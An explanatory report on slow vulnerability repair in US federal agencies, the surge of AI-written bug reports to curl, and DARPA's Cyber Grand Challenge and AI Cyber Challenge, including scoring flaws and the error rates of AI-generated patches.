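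The Commerce Department accepted all three of the auditors' recommendations but objected to the suggestion that it had disobeyed CISA. It had used CISA's template, which tells agencies to list their websites and exclude everything else, and it named four other departments that did the same. The objection is partly fair, but the directive also required every internet-accessible system to be in scope after two years, and a list stops meeting that requirement if nobody adds new systems to it.

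The Defense Department has also had trouble fixing flaws found by its own red teams, employees who attack its networks as an enemy would. In March 2020 its inspector general published a follow-up audit of whether military organisations had repaired what the red teams reported. The audit recommended that the head of Southern Command, which is responsible for operations in Latin America, rank every unrepaired flaw by risk, fix the worst immediately and make a dated plan for the rest. In June 2026 a federal website still listed this recommendation as open, along with three about the number, training and tools of the red teams.

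The inspector general closes a recommendation only after verifying that the organisation has acted, so the flaws may have been fixed while the recommendation was still open. Even so, six years had passed without that verification. Distrust of outside hackers can't explain the delay, because the people who found these flaws worked for the same department.

The department as a whole had 330 open recommendations on cybersecurity in September 2019, some of them from 2011, according to DoD OIG's *Summary of Reports and Testimonies Regarding Department of Defense Cybersecurity*, which also covers work by the GAO. DoW OIG (2026), the same office, renamed when the government began calling the department the Department of War, reviewed 12 reports from 2019 to 2026. The department had completed 35 of their 41 recommendations, which dealt with finding flaws and installing updates.

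That is a good rate, but the auditors kept finding the same weaknesses in different parts of the department. The Air Force did not always fix critical flaws. Contractors that held the department's data were slow to make the network repairs their contracts required. The Defense Information Systems Agency offered staff a mobile app with a flaw that another government agency had already published. As with the nine flaws at the Commerce Department, people fixed the reported case and left similar ones alone.

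### Why repairs lag behind

People often disagree about who owns a faulty system. The Commerce Department said it did not have to list 6 of the 22 missing websites because an outside company ran them. But the department owned the accounts and data on such services. On one public third-party site, Commerce OIG found a password to a bureau's system. A researcher who found it would have had no clear permission to look there and might not have reported it.

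Old software makes ownership harder to trace. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that Apple includes in every Mac and thousands of Windows applications also use. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, describes a meeting with a large US power company whose scanner had found an outdated copy of curl's code in a Windows system folder. The company asked him to update it, but he couldn't. Another application had put the file there, and replacing it without knowing how that application's maker had built it would almost certainly have caused a crash or other faults. The company first had to identify the application and then persuade its maker to update the file.

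Money and staff also limit what agencies can fix. At the Commerce Department, a contractor handled the reports, but each bureau had to make repairs with its own staff, who also had other work. Bureaus blamed recent delays on a lack of time and resources, difficult repairs and separate systems for tracking them. Earlier on, the contractor had notified bureaus by hand, and bureaus had only limited access to the reports about their own websites. Better software, which the auditors recommended, can solve the notification and access problems fairly cheaply, but bureaus would still need programmers who understand their old databases.

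### Fewer staff and many more reports

CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and the White House proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more jobs in its next budget, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Madhu Gottumukkala, then its acting director, defended the staffing cuts at a January 2026 hearing as part of a "mission-first approach" (DiMolfetta, *Democrats press CISA's acting chief over major staffing cuts*, 2026). Gottumukkala's successor, Nick Andersen, has since said the agency will hire 300 people, but it has lost nearly 1,000, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA cuts*. Members of Congress have asked the GAO to examine the effects.

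Each agency fixes its own flaws, so the cuts alone don't show that agencies are ignoring reports. But CISA runs the shared platform and collects the figures needed to spot a growing backlog.

Another federal service, the public database of known vulnerabilities run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has already fallen behind. NIST adds severity ratings to the entries, which help organisations decide what to fix first. A contract lapsed in February 2024, and the backlog of unprocessed entries grew from about 13,000 that June to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST had said it would clear the backlog by September 2024, but auditors found it had no realistic plan to do so.

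Meanwhile, AI has made reports much easier to write. During 2025, the small team behind curl received more and more bounty reports that chatbots had written about flaws that did not exist. The team required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it, according to LWN, a news site about free software. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and the team ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

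By April the junk had gone, and 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, as in 2024, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Reporters still used AI for almost everything they sent, but most reports were now very good. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money. Better AI tools probably mattered too, since maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

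Valid reports create more work for maintainers than invented ones, because a maintainer can discard an invented flaw once they recognise it but must fix a real one, test the fix and publish it. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg's wife had voiced concern about his working hours, according to a post quoted in *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026). At that rate, the team would have to read about 30 reports a month, and confirm and fix about five vulnerabilities among them.

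The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, and no paying customer had trouble. Stenberg could not yet say whether attackers had benefited. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, says the team received seven reports in the first week after the channel reopened, rather than the flood of saved-up reports it had feared. One of the seven described a real, minor flaw.

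In October the team scheduled a release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities, up from ten in the previous one. It moved the release up by a few weeks because one report described a high-severity flaw, a rating Stenberg had given only twice since 2021. If that report had arrived in July, during the pause, it would have waited until August. A volunteer project can accept the risk of such a delay, but a federal agency that closed its channel for a month would struggle to explain how it was still following Directive 20-01.

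Government programmes have responded mainly by automating more of the work. The contractor programme uses scripts and working attacks to screen out false reports. DC3 has also begun "rapid response campaigns". When its analysts notice attackers using a particular flaw, they search the department's networks for every system that has it. The first campaign followed attacks on VMware software in 2025. These campaigns address the weakness that the Commerce auditors found, because the analysts don't wait for a researcher to name each affected page. The Commerce Department now lets researchers use automated scanners, which should uncover more flaws but will also give its bureaus more reports to handle.

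Sorting reports faster does not make repairs faster. DoW OIG warns that attackers can now exploit a newly known weakness within hours, and that one AI developer's latest model has found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in testing. The inspector general therefore wants DoW to reconsider its repair timelines. The Commerce Department often missed its strictest repair deadline, which is 15 days.

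## How did the Cyber Grand Challenge work, and what did its result show?

The Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that DARPA ran from 2014 to 2016, showed that computers working without human help could find flaws in simple programs, prove them with working attacks and repair them. It did not show that they could defend a real network. One independent analyst calculated that a machine that did nothing in the final would have come third and won $750,000.

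DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, wanted to remove the kind of delay that disclosure programmes still face because people find, confirm and repair each flaw by hand. *CGC*, DARPA's summary of the contest, calls this process "effectively artisanal". The agency wanted a cyber reasoning system, a single program that would do all three jobs at machine speed.

### A hacking contest without hackers

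More than 100 teams entered. About halfway through the programme, their systems had 24 hours to repair 131 programs they had never seen and to show how to crash the originals. Seven teams reached the final, including engineers from the defence contractor Raytheon, a two-person team from the University of Idaho, and Shellphish, a group of hackers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who had built their first system in two and a half weeks. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that one of the teams that crashed the most programs failed to qualify because its repairs performed too poorly.

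The final was a capture the flag contest held on a stage in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. In this kind of hacking contest, each team defends its own copies of prepared programs and attacks the other teams' copies. DARPA gave each team 64 powerful servers and cut the servers off from the outside world. Communications of the ACM reported that the only data link out was a robot that moved Blu-ray discs, and put the contest's budget at $55 million. The people who had built the competing machines watched from couches near the stage for nearly twelve hours and could not fix anything.

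The organisers divided the game into 96 rounds of at least five minutes and brought in 82 programs over the day, usually scoring 15 at a time. Every machine began with an identical copy of each program. It could send the organisers an attack to run against a rival's copy, or replace its own copy with a repaired one. An attack succeeded if it crashed the program in a prearranged way that proved control over it, or if it read four bytes of secret data. Every machine could download its rivals' repaired copies, so a repair that merely hid a flaw might not protect a machine for long. First prize was $2 million, second $1 million and third $750,000.

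DARPA made the task much easier by writing an operating system for it, called DECREE. An ordinary program relies on the operating system to open files, send data or start other programs. Linux offers more than 300 such operations, and a tool that analyses programs needs a model of each one. DECREE offered only seven, and its programs could not store files. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that many members of the Santa Barbara team thought this simplification did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

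### How Mayhem found flaws and repaired them

The winning system, Mayhem, came from ForAllSecure, a small company led by David Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Mayhem combined two ways of looking for flaws.

The first was fuzzing, which means feeding a program altered inputs until it fails. A typical fuzzer starts with an ordinary input, changes a few characters and runs the program. If the altered input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. The method is fast and needs no understanding of the program, but it gets stuck when the program requires one particular value.

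Suppose a program asks for a number, multiplies it by three, adds one, and continues only if the result is 22,222. A four-byte number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a fuzzer would probably spend a long time guessing. Symbolic execution, Mayhem's other method, works out which inputs reach which code. It treats the number as an unknown, *x*, follows the program to the check, and gets the equation 3*x* + 1 = 22,222. An equation solver then finds that *x* is 7,407.

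Symbolic execution also has a weakness. Each yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of routes through it, so forty in a row could produce about a trillion routes, far too many to examine. Mayhem's two parts therefore passed useful inputs back and forth through a database, as Brumley explained in a blog post quoted by Defense One (2016). In the example, symbolic execution would supply 7,407, and the fuzzer would then start altering the program's next input.

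Say the program then prompts for a name and sets aside space for 20 characters, without checking the length. The fuzzer soon enters a longer name. The extra characters spill over into the place where the program keeps the address of its next instruction, and the program crashes. To turn the crash into an attack, the machine works out which characters landed on that address and replaces them with an address of its choice, which gives it control over what the program does next.

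*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution found 33%. These figures understate symbolic execution's contribution, because it often got the search past a difficult check and the fuzzer then found the bug beyond it. Brumley's team first looked for the single best technique but concluded that this was a mistake.

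Mayhem prepared several repairs for each program. Some were general protections that make many kinds of attack harder, whether or not anyone has found a flaw. Others added a safety check at the place where the program had crashed. Mayhem also generated tests from the original program and ran them on each repaired version to check whether it still worked and how much slower it ran.

Mayhem then had to decide whether to use any of the repairs. If the best one slowed a program or increased its memory use by more than about 5%, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless it had reason to think a rival was attacking. This caution suited the scoring rules well. Team Shellphish counted only ten programs that Mayhem repaired during the final.

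### What a perfect machine and an idle one would score

In each round, a machine earned points for every program in play:

**score = availability × security × evaluation × 100**

- **Availability** ran from 0 to 1. It measured whether the machine's copy still did its job, and did it about as fast and with about as little memory as the original. The first 5% of extra running time or memory was free.
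- **Security** was 2 if no rival had successfully attacked the copy in that round and 1 if any rival had.
- **Evaluation** ran from 1 to 2 and rewarded attacks. A machine that broke into two of its six rivals' copies got 1 + 2/6, or about 1.33.

Here is what three machines would earn from one program in one round:

- A perfect machine keeps its copy working, stops every attack and breaks into all six rivals: 1 × 2 × 2 × 100 = **400**.
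- An idle machine that nobody successfully attacks: 1 × 2 × 1 × 100 = **200**.
- An idle machine that a rival does successfully attack: 1 × 1 × 1 × 100 = **100**.

A machine that did nothing thus got half of the maximum score whenever its rivals failed to find a flaw, although the organisers had deliberately put at least one in every program. In the stricter qualifying round, the organisers ran their own attacks against each entry, and a team that handed back the original program scored zero. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), written by the people who designed the scoring, explains that they dropped these attacks from the final because they expected them to stop working once the machines began changing their programs.

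Repairs also lowered a machine's score. When a machine replaced a program, the program's availability fell to zero for a round, because downtime does harm in real life too. A machine therefore lost 200 points if it replaced a program that nobody was attacking. It regained 100 points in each later round in which the repair stopped an attack, so the repair raised its total score only if it stopped attacks in more than two rounds.

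Most repairs had no attack to stop, because the machines managed to exploit only 20 of the 82 programs. Team Shellphish had expected about 70% to be exploited, based on the qualifying round, and its machine, Mechanical Phish, repaired nearly everything as soon as it could. The team lost about 17,000 points to downtime. It later calculated that it would have come second if it had repaired nothing, and first, with 271,506 points, if it had repaired each program only after finding an attack on it. First place would have earned the team another $1.25 million.

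The teams might have chosen better if they had known the full rules. DARPA kept the exact penalty for slow programs secret so that nobody could exploit it, and let teams learn about it only through short practice sessions. Price and colleagues concluded that this created too much ambiguity and led some teams to model the penalty wrongly.

Secrecy did not prevent gaming either. The organisers had padded small programs with an unneeded PDF file and code to read it, so that these programs would not receive disproportionately large penalties. Teams found that they could remove the padding and add in its place the heavy general-purpose protections that the penalty was supposed to discourage. One team's attacks scored and then left the rival's computer running an endless loop, which could slow all the rival's other programs.

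### A machine that did nothing would have come third

Mayhem won despite a serious breakdown. According to DARPA's event log (2016), ForAllSecure noticed during the final that Mayhem's attacks weren't appearing in the public data and asked for a full reboot if it had stopped sending them. The organisers found that it was sending attacks labelled with invalid program numbers. The pseudonymous security researcher fuzyll (2016) says that Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. Team Shellphish puts the trouble earlier, saying Mayhem captured its last flag in round 49. Both accounts may be right, because Mayhem could have stopped scoring well before it stopped working.

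The winner had sat out a third of the game, so fuzyll wrote a short script to estimate how well a machine would have done by sitting out all of it. The script used the data DARPA had published from every round. For each program in each round, it checked whether any attack had succeeded against any team. If one had, the script gave the idle machine 100 points, on the assumption that the attack would have worked on it too. Otherwise it gave 200.

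There were 1,422 such cases, and an attack succeeded in 259 of them. The idle machine's total was therefore 1,163 × 200 + 259 × 100 = 258,500. The table lists this total alongside the official results.

| Machine | Points | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,542 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | +3,536 |
| *An idle machine* | *258,500* | *0* |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,048 |
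| Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,741 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −10,966 |
| Jima | 246,437 | −12,063 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −22,252 |

Five of the seven finalists would have scored more by doing nothing. Even Mayhem gained its whole advantage over an idle machine by round 37, when it was 11,927 points ahead. Over the remaining 58 rounds, that lead shrank by 385 points.

The analyst gave two caveats. The calculation relied on the organisers' scores, not all of which fuzyll had been able to audit. It could also have missed attacks that a machine launched after all its rivals had repaired the flaw. Such an attack would have left no trace in the results because it failed against every rival, but it would have worked on an idle machine.

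The idle machine could have suffered 40 such hidden attacks and still stayed ahead of Mechanical Phish. Team Shellphish made a separate, more pessimistic estimate, assuming that once an attack had worked against anyone, it would keep working on the idle machine for as long as the program stayed in play. The idle machine would then have scored 255,678 points, still enough for third place. The team also doubted that there had been many hidden attacks, because Mayhem had left most of its programs unrepaired and would have been an easy target.

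Measurement error casts more doubt on the exact ranking. All seven machines should have had identical availability scores when a program first appeared, before anyone could alter it, but their averages ranged from 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish to 0.9985 for Jima. The analyst's idle machine had a perfect 1 throughout. If it had been as unlucky as Mechanical Phish in every round, it would have scored about 254,000 and finished just behind Mechanical Phish. Its third place is therefore uncertain, but it would still have beaten four of the seven machines.

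Despite this result, fuzyll thought the game's design was sound. General protections against attack already existed, and DARPA wanted machines that understood a particular flaw well enough to attack it and repair it precisely. Without attacks from the organisers, only a machine that could do both would score well consistently. In fuzyll's view, the idle machine did well because the problem was hard and the systems were incomplete. The teams also had to prepare without fully knowing the rules, and may have put too little effort into attacking and keeping their programs running.

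This is a good defence of rewarding attacks, but it doesn't justify the 200 points for leaving a known hole open. The security factor measured whether six rivals had exploited a program. They usually hadn't, so a vulnerable program often got the same mark as a well-defended one. The Pentagon's bounty had a similar problem, since nobody could tell whether a page without reports was secure or unexamined. DARPA was better placed to tell, because its organisers knew where the flaws were. Price and colleagues acknowledge that using their own attacks in the final might have given teams more reason to defend their programs and shown the value of the teams' repairs more clearly.

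A test needs a do-nothing baseline so that we can see how much of a score the system earned. Mayhem scored 270,042, almost half of the maximum of 568,800, but a machine that sat idle would have scored 258,500. Mayhem earned less than 4% of the 310,300 points available above that baseline. This measure is harsh, because no machine could have earned all of those points against competent rivals, but it reflects what Mayhem's attacks and repairs contributed much better than the raw score does.

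The baseline also takes little effort. The designers advise anyone planning such a contest to imagine a team that does nothing, and they calculated that it would get 100 or 200 points per program. They could not know beforehand how rarely the machines would attack one another successfully, but a trial game with one idle player might have shown them. DARPA deserves credit for releasing the data, because outsiders could not have discovered the problem without it.

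### Last place against human hackers

Mayhem then competed in the human capture-the-flag contest at the hacker convention DEF CON. The organisers had adopted the machines' format that year so that the winning machine could take part. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points, according to the official results from Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), which ran the contest. The team above it had 73,368, and the winners, Carnegie Mellon's PPP, had 113,555.

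The organisers noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game, and Brumley wrote that it was beating some of them on two of the three days. Mayhem was within 2% of fourteenth place. But a format that gives points to idle teams makes scores look close. In the machines' final, a team that did nothing would have scored 96% of Mayhem's winning total. Nobody appears to have published the same calculation for DEF CON, so we can't say how much Mayhem's skill contributed to keeping it near the human teams. A human team that repaired its programs too often could also have fallen behind a machine that did very little.

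Individual flaws are more informative. Brumley, who also mentored PPP, recalled that its members suspected one line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an attack in a fraction of a second because it could keep track of a combination of conditions too complicated for a person. But humans were better at guessing where to look and could invent kinds of attack that nobody had programmed into a machine. Brumley was selling Mayhem, which had just come last, but his account of it is fairly modest.

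Shellphish, the only team to qualify for both contests, let Mechanical Phish work alongside its human members at DEF CON. The machine recorded the inputs they gave a program while looking for flaws, then altered them as a fuzzer would. This let it reach deep into programs that it could not have explored alone. More than half of the vulnerabilities the team found came from the machine building on human input, according to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues. The team finished tenth. There was no human-only Shellphish team for comparison, so the value of the machine's help is uncertain, but the division of labour makes sense given what Brumley saw.

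### Simple programs and real networks

The scores understate some of what the machines did. They found flaws that the organisers had put in and others that nobody had intended. For years, researchers had used a famous flaw in the email program Sendmail as an example of what automated tools could not find. Mechanical Phish demonstrated a flaw modelled on it. Michael Walker, who managed the contest for DARPA, told Communications of the ACM that this was "a huge thing".

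The machines could also respond to one another. *DARPA CGC Recap*, a post to a security mailing list, describes an exchange that began with one machine reading secret data from a rival's program. The rival replaced the program with a version that blocked code planted by an attacker from running. The first machine rebuilt its attack from fragments of the program's own code, and the rival then blocked that attack with a filter that recognised part of the secret data's address. All this took less time than good human hackers would have needed to launch one attack. However, the rival's first change may not have been a response, because it was part of a standard set that its team applied to some programs anyway.

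*Cyber Grand Challenge*, by DARPA's partner MIT Lincoln Laboratory, states that the competitors' software "automatically detected and fixed" flaws in programs it had never seen. This is accurate for programs written for DECREE. Software could already detect some flaws automatically in ordinary programs. Brumley's group had earlier run Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, for an average of five minutes each. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 attacks that would give an intruder control of the computer.

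Repair was much less mature. Mechanical Phish repaired 78 of the 82 programs in the final, but it had to withdraw ten of the repaired versions because they no longer worked and seven because they performed too poorly. In earlier tests, the failure rate had been under 2%. The programs were small and ran on an operating system built for the contest, and the team doubted that its repair method would work well enough on large or complex programs. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compared the contest to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which took place in a desert and had entrants that would have struggled in a city.

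The organisers also gave the machines help that defenders of real networks often lack. They tested every repaired program and reported how well it still worked, so a machine could withdraw a bad repair within a few rounds. An agency with a 20-year-old benefits database may have no complete set of tests, and its staff may learn that a repair has broken something only when people stop receiving payments.

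## Did the Cyber Grand Challenge change automated defence?

The Cyber Grand Challenge produced research tools, experienced teams and one successful product, but people still did most defensive work. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA ran a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems found and repaired flaws in copies of real open-source software. By late 2026 general-purpose AI models were finding flaws far faster than people could check and fix them.

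### What the 2016 contest left behind

DARPA hoped that its first contest would "spark a revolution in automated cyber defense" (*"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge*, 2016). The contest has had a modest effect on research. Shellphish had built its machine around angr, a free toolkit that its members wrote for analysing programs without their source code. DARPA also published the contest's programs, which were small and had known flaws, so researchers could test new tools on them. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2016 paper that presented angr when describing the methods that teams used in the second contest. The work was evidently still useful nine years later, although the university researchers who wrote angr might have built such a toolkit without a contest.

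Some of the people involved in 2016 also returned. Shellphish, which came third that year, reached the final again in 2025 and came fifth. Lacrosse, another 2025 finalist, drew on FuzzBomb, an automatic repair system described in 2016. But Shellphish had competed in human hacking contests before DARPA offered it any money, so the Cyber Grand Challenge gave an existing group a new problem.

The contest had its clearest effect on the winner's business. ForAllSecure predates the contest (Carnegie Mellon University dates it to 2012), but the Pentagon hired it in 2017, soon after its victory, for continuous penetration testing and custom patching, CyberScoop reported. In 2020 the company won a five-year contract, which Eversden (2020) put at $45 million, to test weapons software. That figure was the most the Pentagon could spend. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of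 Defense* calls the deal a "$45 million ceiling contract".

The product did less than the contest machine. Eversden reported that it found bugs and showed users how to trigger them, but left users to deal with them. ForAllSecure went through ten versions of Mayhem in a few years and added tutorials. David Brumley, its chief executive, told Eversden that a contest system "only has to work for the developers", whereas a product must install and run repeatedly at sites its makers have never seen.

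Bugcrowd, a bounty company, agreed to buy the business behind Mayhem in November 2025 for an undisclosed price. By then the business had raised $36 million from investors and counted Cloudflare and Deloitte among its customers, according to The Stack. The deal gave Bugcrowd another way to find flaws for its clients.

### Why defence did not become autonomous

Companies automated part of the work after 2016. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service continuously feeds altered inputs to more than 1,000 open-source projects and reports the crashes, but it does not repair the code. Other tools also tended to handle a single stage, such as finding a crash or proposing a fix. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that systems covering the whole process remained uncommon.

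Real software is harder to search for bugs than the contest's programs were. A fuzzer that changes characters at random rarely produces a valid PDF containing a form, so it seldom reaches the code that handles forms. Symbolic execution is also harder, because a large program on an ordinary operating system has far more execution paths and outside interactions to model.

Repair was probably the bigger obstacle. A machine can detect a crash, but to fix the program it also needs a description of what the program should have done, and real software rarely comes with tests as thorough as the contest's.

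Software owners also had to change how they worked. Brumley complained that the Defense Department thought of security as a task after which "you're done". Automated testing is most useful to an organisation that retests its software after every change and has programmers ready to act on the results.

### A second contest, on real software

By 2023 large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, could read and write computer code. DARPA started the AI Cyber Challenge to find out whether LLMs could help both find and repair software flaws. ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, joined as a partner and committed $20 million, according to the agency's *AI Cyber Challenge showcases AI's Power to secure America's hospitals*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied models, computing and advice. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024, and seven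 went on to the final a year later.

The machines no longer attacked one another. Instead, the organisers planted flaws in copies of real projects, including curl and the network analysis program Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones but making them new so that an LLM could not have learned the answers in training. Tasks that covered a whole program lasted 12 hours, and those that covered a recent change to a program lasted six. Each team received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of LLM credits for the final. It ran for 143 hours, during which nobody could touch the systems.

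Zhang and colleagues describe the scoring as designed around what helps a software maintainer. A system could earn points in four ways:

- up to 2 points for an input that proved a flaw by making the program fail
- up to 6 points for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working
- up to 1 point for judging whether a warning from a code scanner was genuine
- up to 7 points for correctly linking the proof, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw, with an equal loss for a wrong link

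The first three rewards fell steadily to half their starting value by the deadline. Suppose a system proved a flaw almost immediately, for 2 points, and patched it halfway through the task, for 4.5. Correctly linking the proof to the patch would earn half their sum, 3.25, for a total of 9.75. If the system linked the proof to the wrong patch, it would lose 3.25 instead.

The organisers then multiplied the points for each task by an accuracy factor, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate:

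**accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴**

A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its points, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. DARPA wanted to discourage spam without punishing experiments, but the penalty was lenient by a maintainer's standards. A system that was right only 15% of the time, as people reporting flaws to curl were in early 2026, would have kept 48% of its points.

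This time an idle system would have scored zero, because every point depended on a useful submission. The organisers also published the whole scoring formula and tested each patch against their own proofs and those from every team. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself, which hurt systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them.

Before the final, the organisers spent three months testing their own equipment and then held three unscored rounds with increasing numbers of tasks. Teams could not intervene in their systems during these rounds, as in the final. Zhang and colleagues report that the rehearsals exposed problems on both the organisers' and the teams' sides that would otherwise have caused failures in the final. Any team that accepted prize money had to publish its system's code so that the public could use the technology it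 had funded.

### What the systems found, and three ways to count it

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. At the awards ceremony, Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, put the number of planted flaws at 70, as his slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* show. DARPA later reviewed the total and corrected it to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%.

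DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) states that teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, up from 25% in the semifinal, but those figures are shares of all planted flaws. Of the flaws they found, teams patched 43 of 54 (80%) in the final and 15 of 22 (68%) in the semifinal. The systems therefore improved much more at finding flaws than at patching the ones they found, although the two rounds used different programs and can't be compared exactly.

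The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 at the ceremony, 11 of them with patches. Zhang and colleagues, who later had the full contest database, list 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. *Hack to the Future*, by Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a nonprofit that oversaw the reporting of these flaws, lists 27. Specialists hired for the job reproduced all 27. The later counts are probably higher because people had more time to examine the results, but no one has published a list that reconciles the three counts.

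Woeste's 27 bugs were real, but not all of them were security problems. Maintainers had already fixed some. Others fell outside what a project tries to protect against. For example, Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warns users to expect "any type of Exception" when it processes a file, so it does not treat an input that only causes an exception as a vulnerability. Woeste suggests that AI systems should read a project's documentation and apply its definition of a vulnerability before reporting anything.

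DARPA also announced an average cost of about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Carney's slides, a successful task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a scanner's warning or a link between them, so one flaw could produce several successes. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and LLMs, which would pay for about 2,360 successful tasks at $152 each. The contest had fewer than 100 known flaws.

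The $359,000 works out to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched. That is too high for someone running a single system, because seven teams searched the same programs, but it also leaves out the prizes and two years of engineering. Neither the total nor the average can be used to estimate what it would cost a software owner to find and fix the next flaw.

### The winner kept running

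Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won by a wide margin. The table gives the scores and accuracy rates from Carney's slides, with the main problems Zhang and colleagues identified.

| Team | Score | Accurate submissions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | Unavailable for one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | No activity after the third of seven phases |
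| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | No activity after the fourth phase |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | Bursts of invalid patches |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | A configuration fault |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | A fault in submitting patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | Ran out of computing resources and crashed |

Team Atlanta was already ahead late in the second phase, but it gained most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped working. Theori had about 227 points, more than Trail of Bits, before a 16-point accuracy penalty dropped it from second place to third and cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

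Zhang and colleagues used standard tools to test how hard the flaws were to find and repair. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, patched 33, and a very simple agent built for security repairs patched 31. The researchers concluded that a system that reliably applied such basic methods would have finished in the contest's top three.

The tests with standard tools were easier than the contest, however. The researchers ran the fuzzer only on the parts of each program that contained flaws, and gave the repair agents an input that triggered each flaw. A contestant had to find the right part among as many as 55, divide up its computing power and avoid reporting the same flaw twice. Wireshark alone produced 47 test programs of about 455 megabytes each, enough to fill some systems' disks. The standard-tool results show that many flaws were easy,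 but not what a simple system would have scored in the contest.

Several competitors helped write the study, including Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta, the winning team, and all the teams reviewed relevant parts of it before submission. Even so, its main conclusion attributes much of the victory to rivals' breakdowns. It also recommends that future organisers enter simple systems of their own, which would have provided a baseline for the teams' scores from the start.

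LLMs did make a difference. The contestants found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java programs. Some could be triggered only by an input in a complicated format, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF, and others only by compressed or encoded text. An LLM can read the code that checks the format and write a short program that produces a valid input, which the fuzzer can then alter. This addresses the weakness that had limited fuzzing since 2016.

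### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

An automatic patch usually has to pass three checks: the program must still build, the original attack must fail, and the program's own tests must pass. Suppose an AI system repairs the housing office's web page by refusing any entry that contains "1 = 1". The patch passes all three checks, but an attacker can type "2 = 2" instead. If the system refuses every entry that contains a letter, it stops both attacks but locks out any tenant whose case number contains a letter.

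Zhang and colleagues had two people review the standard agents' patches that had passed every automatic check. The reviewers judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of the simple agent's 57 (46%) wrong. Some patches stopped an endless loop by arbitrarily limiting the repetitions, without fixing the cause. One prevented a crash in an image library but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours. Others repaired only the place where the program had crashed, the same mistake that people made at the Commerce Department.

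Reviewing the 110 patches took two person-weeks, or roughly 45 minutes each. The two agents had cost $341 to run, about $3 per patch. Plausible patches are now so cheap to write that most of the cost is in checking whether they are correct.

Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, but later results suggest the problem has persisted. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the team behind OSS-CRS, a tool for running the contest's systems, reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found 20% to 40% of them wrong. *PatchBench* (2026) covers newer models and two of the contest's systems, and on average 63.4% of patches passed its tests of whether the program still behaved as intended. In *CodeMechanic* (2026), another test of automatic repair, 17 of the 51 patches that blocked the original attack were equivalent to the developers' repair.

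Checking patches more carefully helps. Shellphish ran a fuzzer on each patched program for another five minutes before submitting the patch, and none of its submitted patches counted as inaccurate, though it submitted relatively few. Diecks reports that generating patches with several systems and selecting the most promising patch usually matched or beat the best single system.

Human review is an imperfect standard too. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judging each one, and all five agreed on only 118 (62%). The developers did not maintain the programs, so they often had to guess what the code was meant to do. The 38% and 46% error rates therefore depend partly on the reviewers, although rejecting an image with the wrong colours doesn't require fine judgement.

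### From published code to working tools

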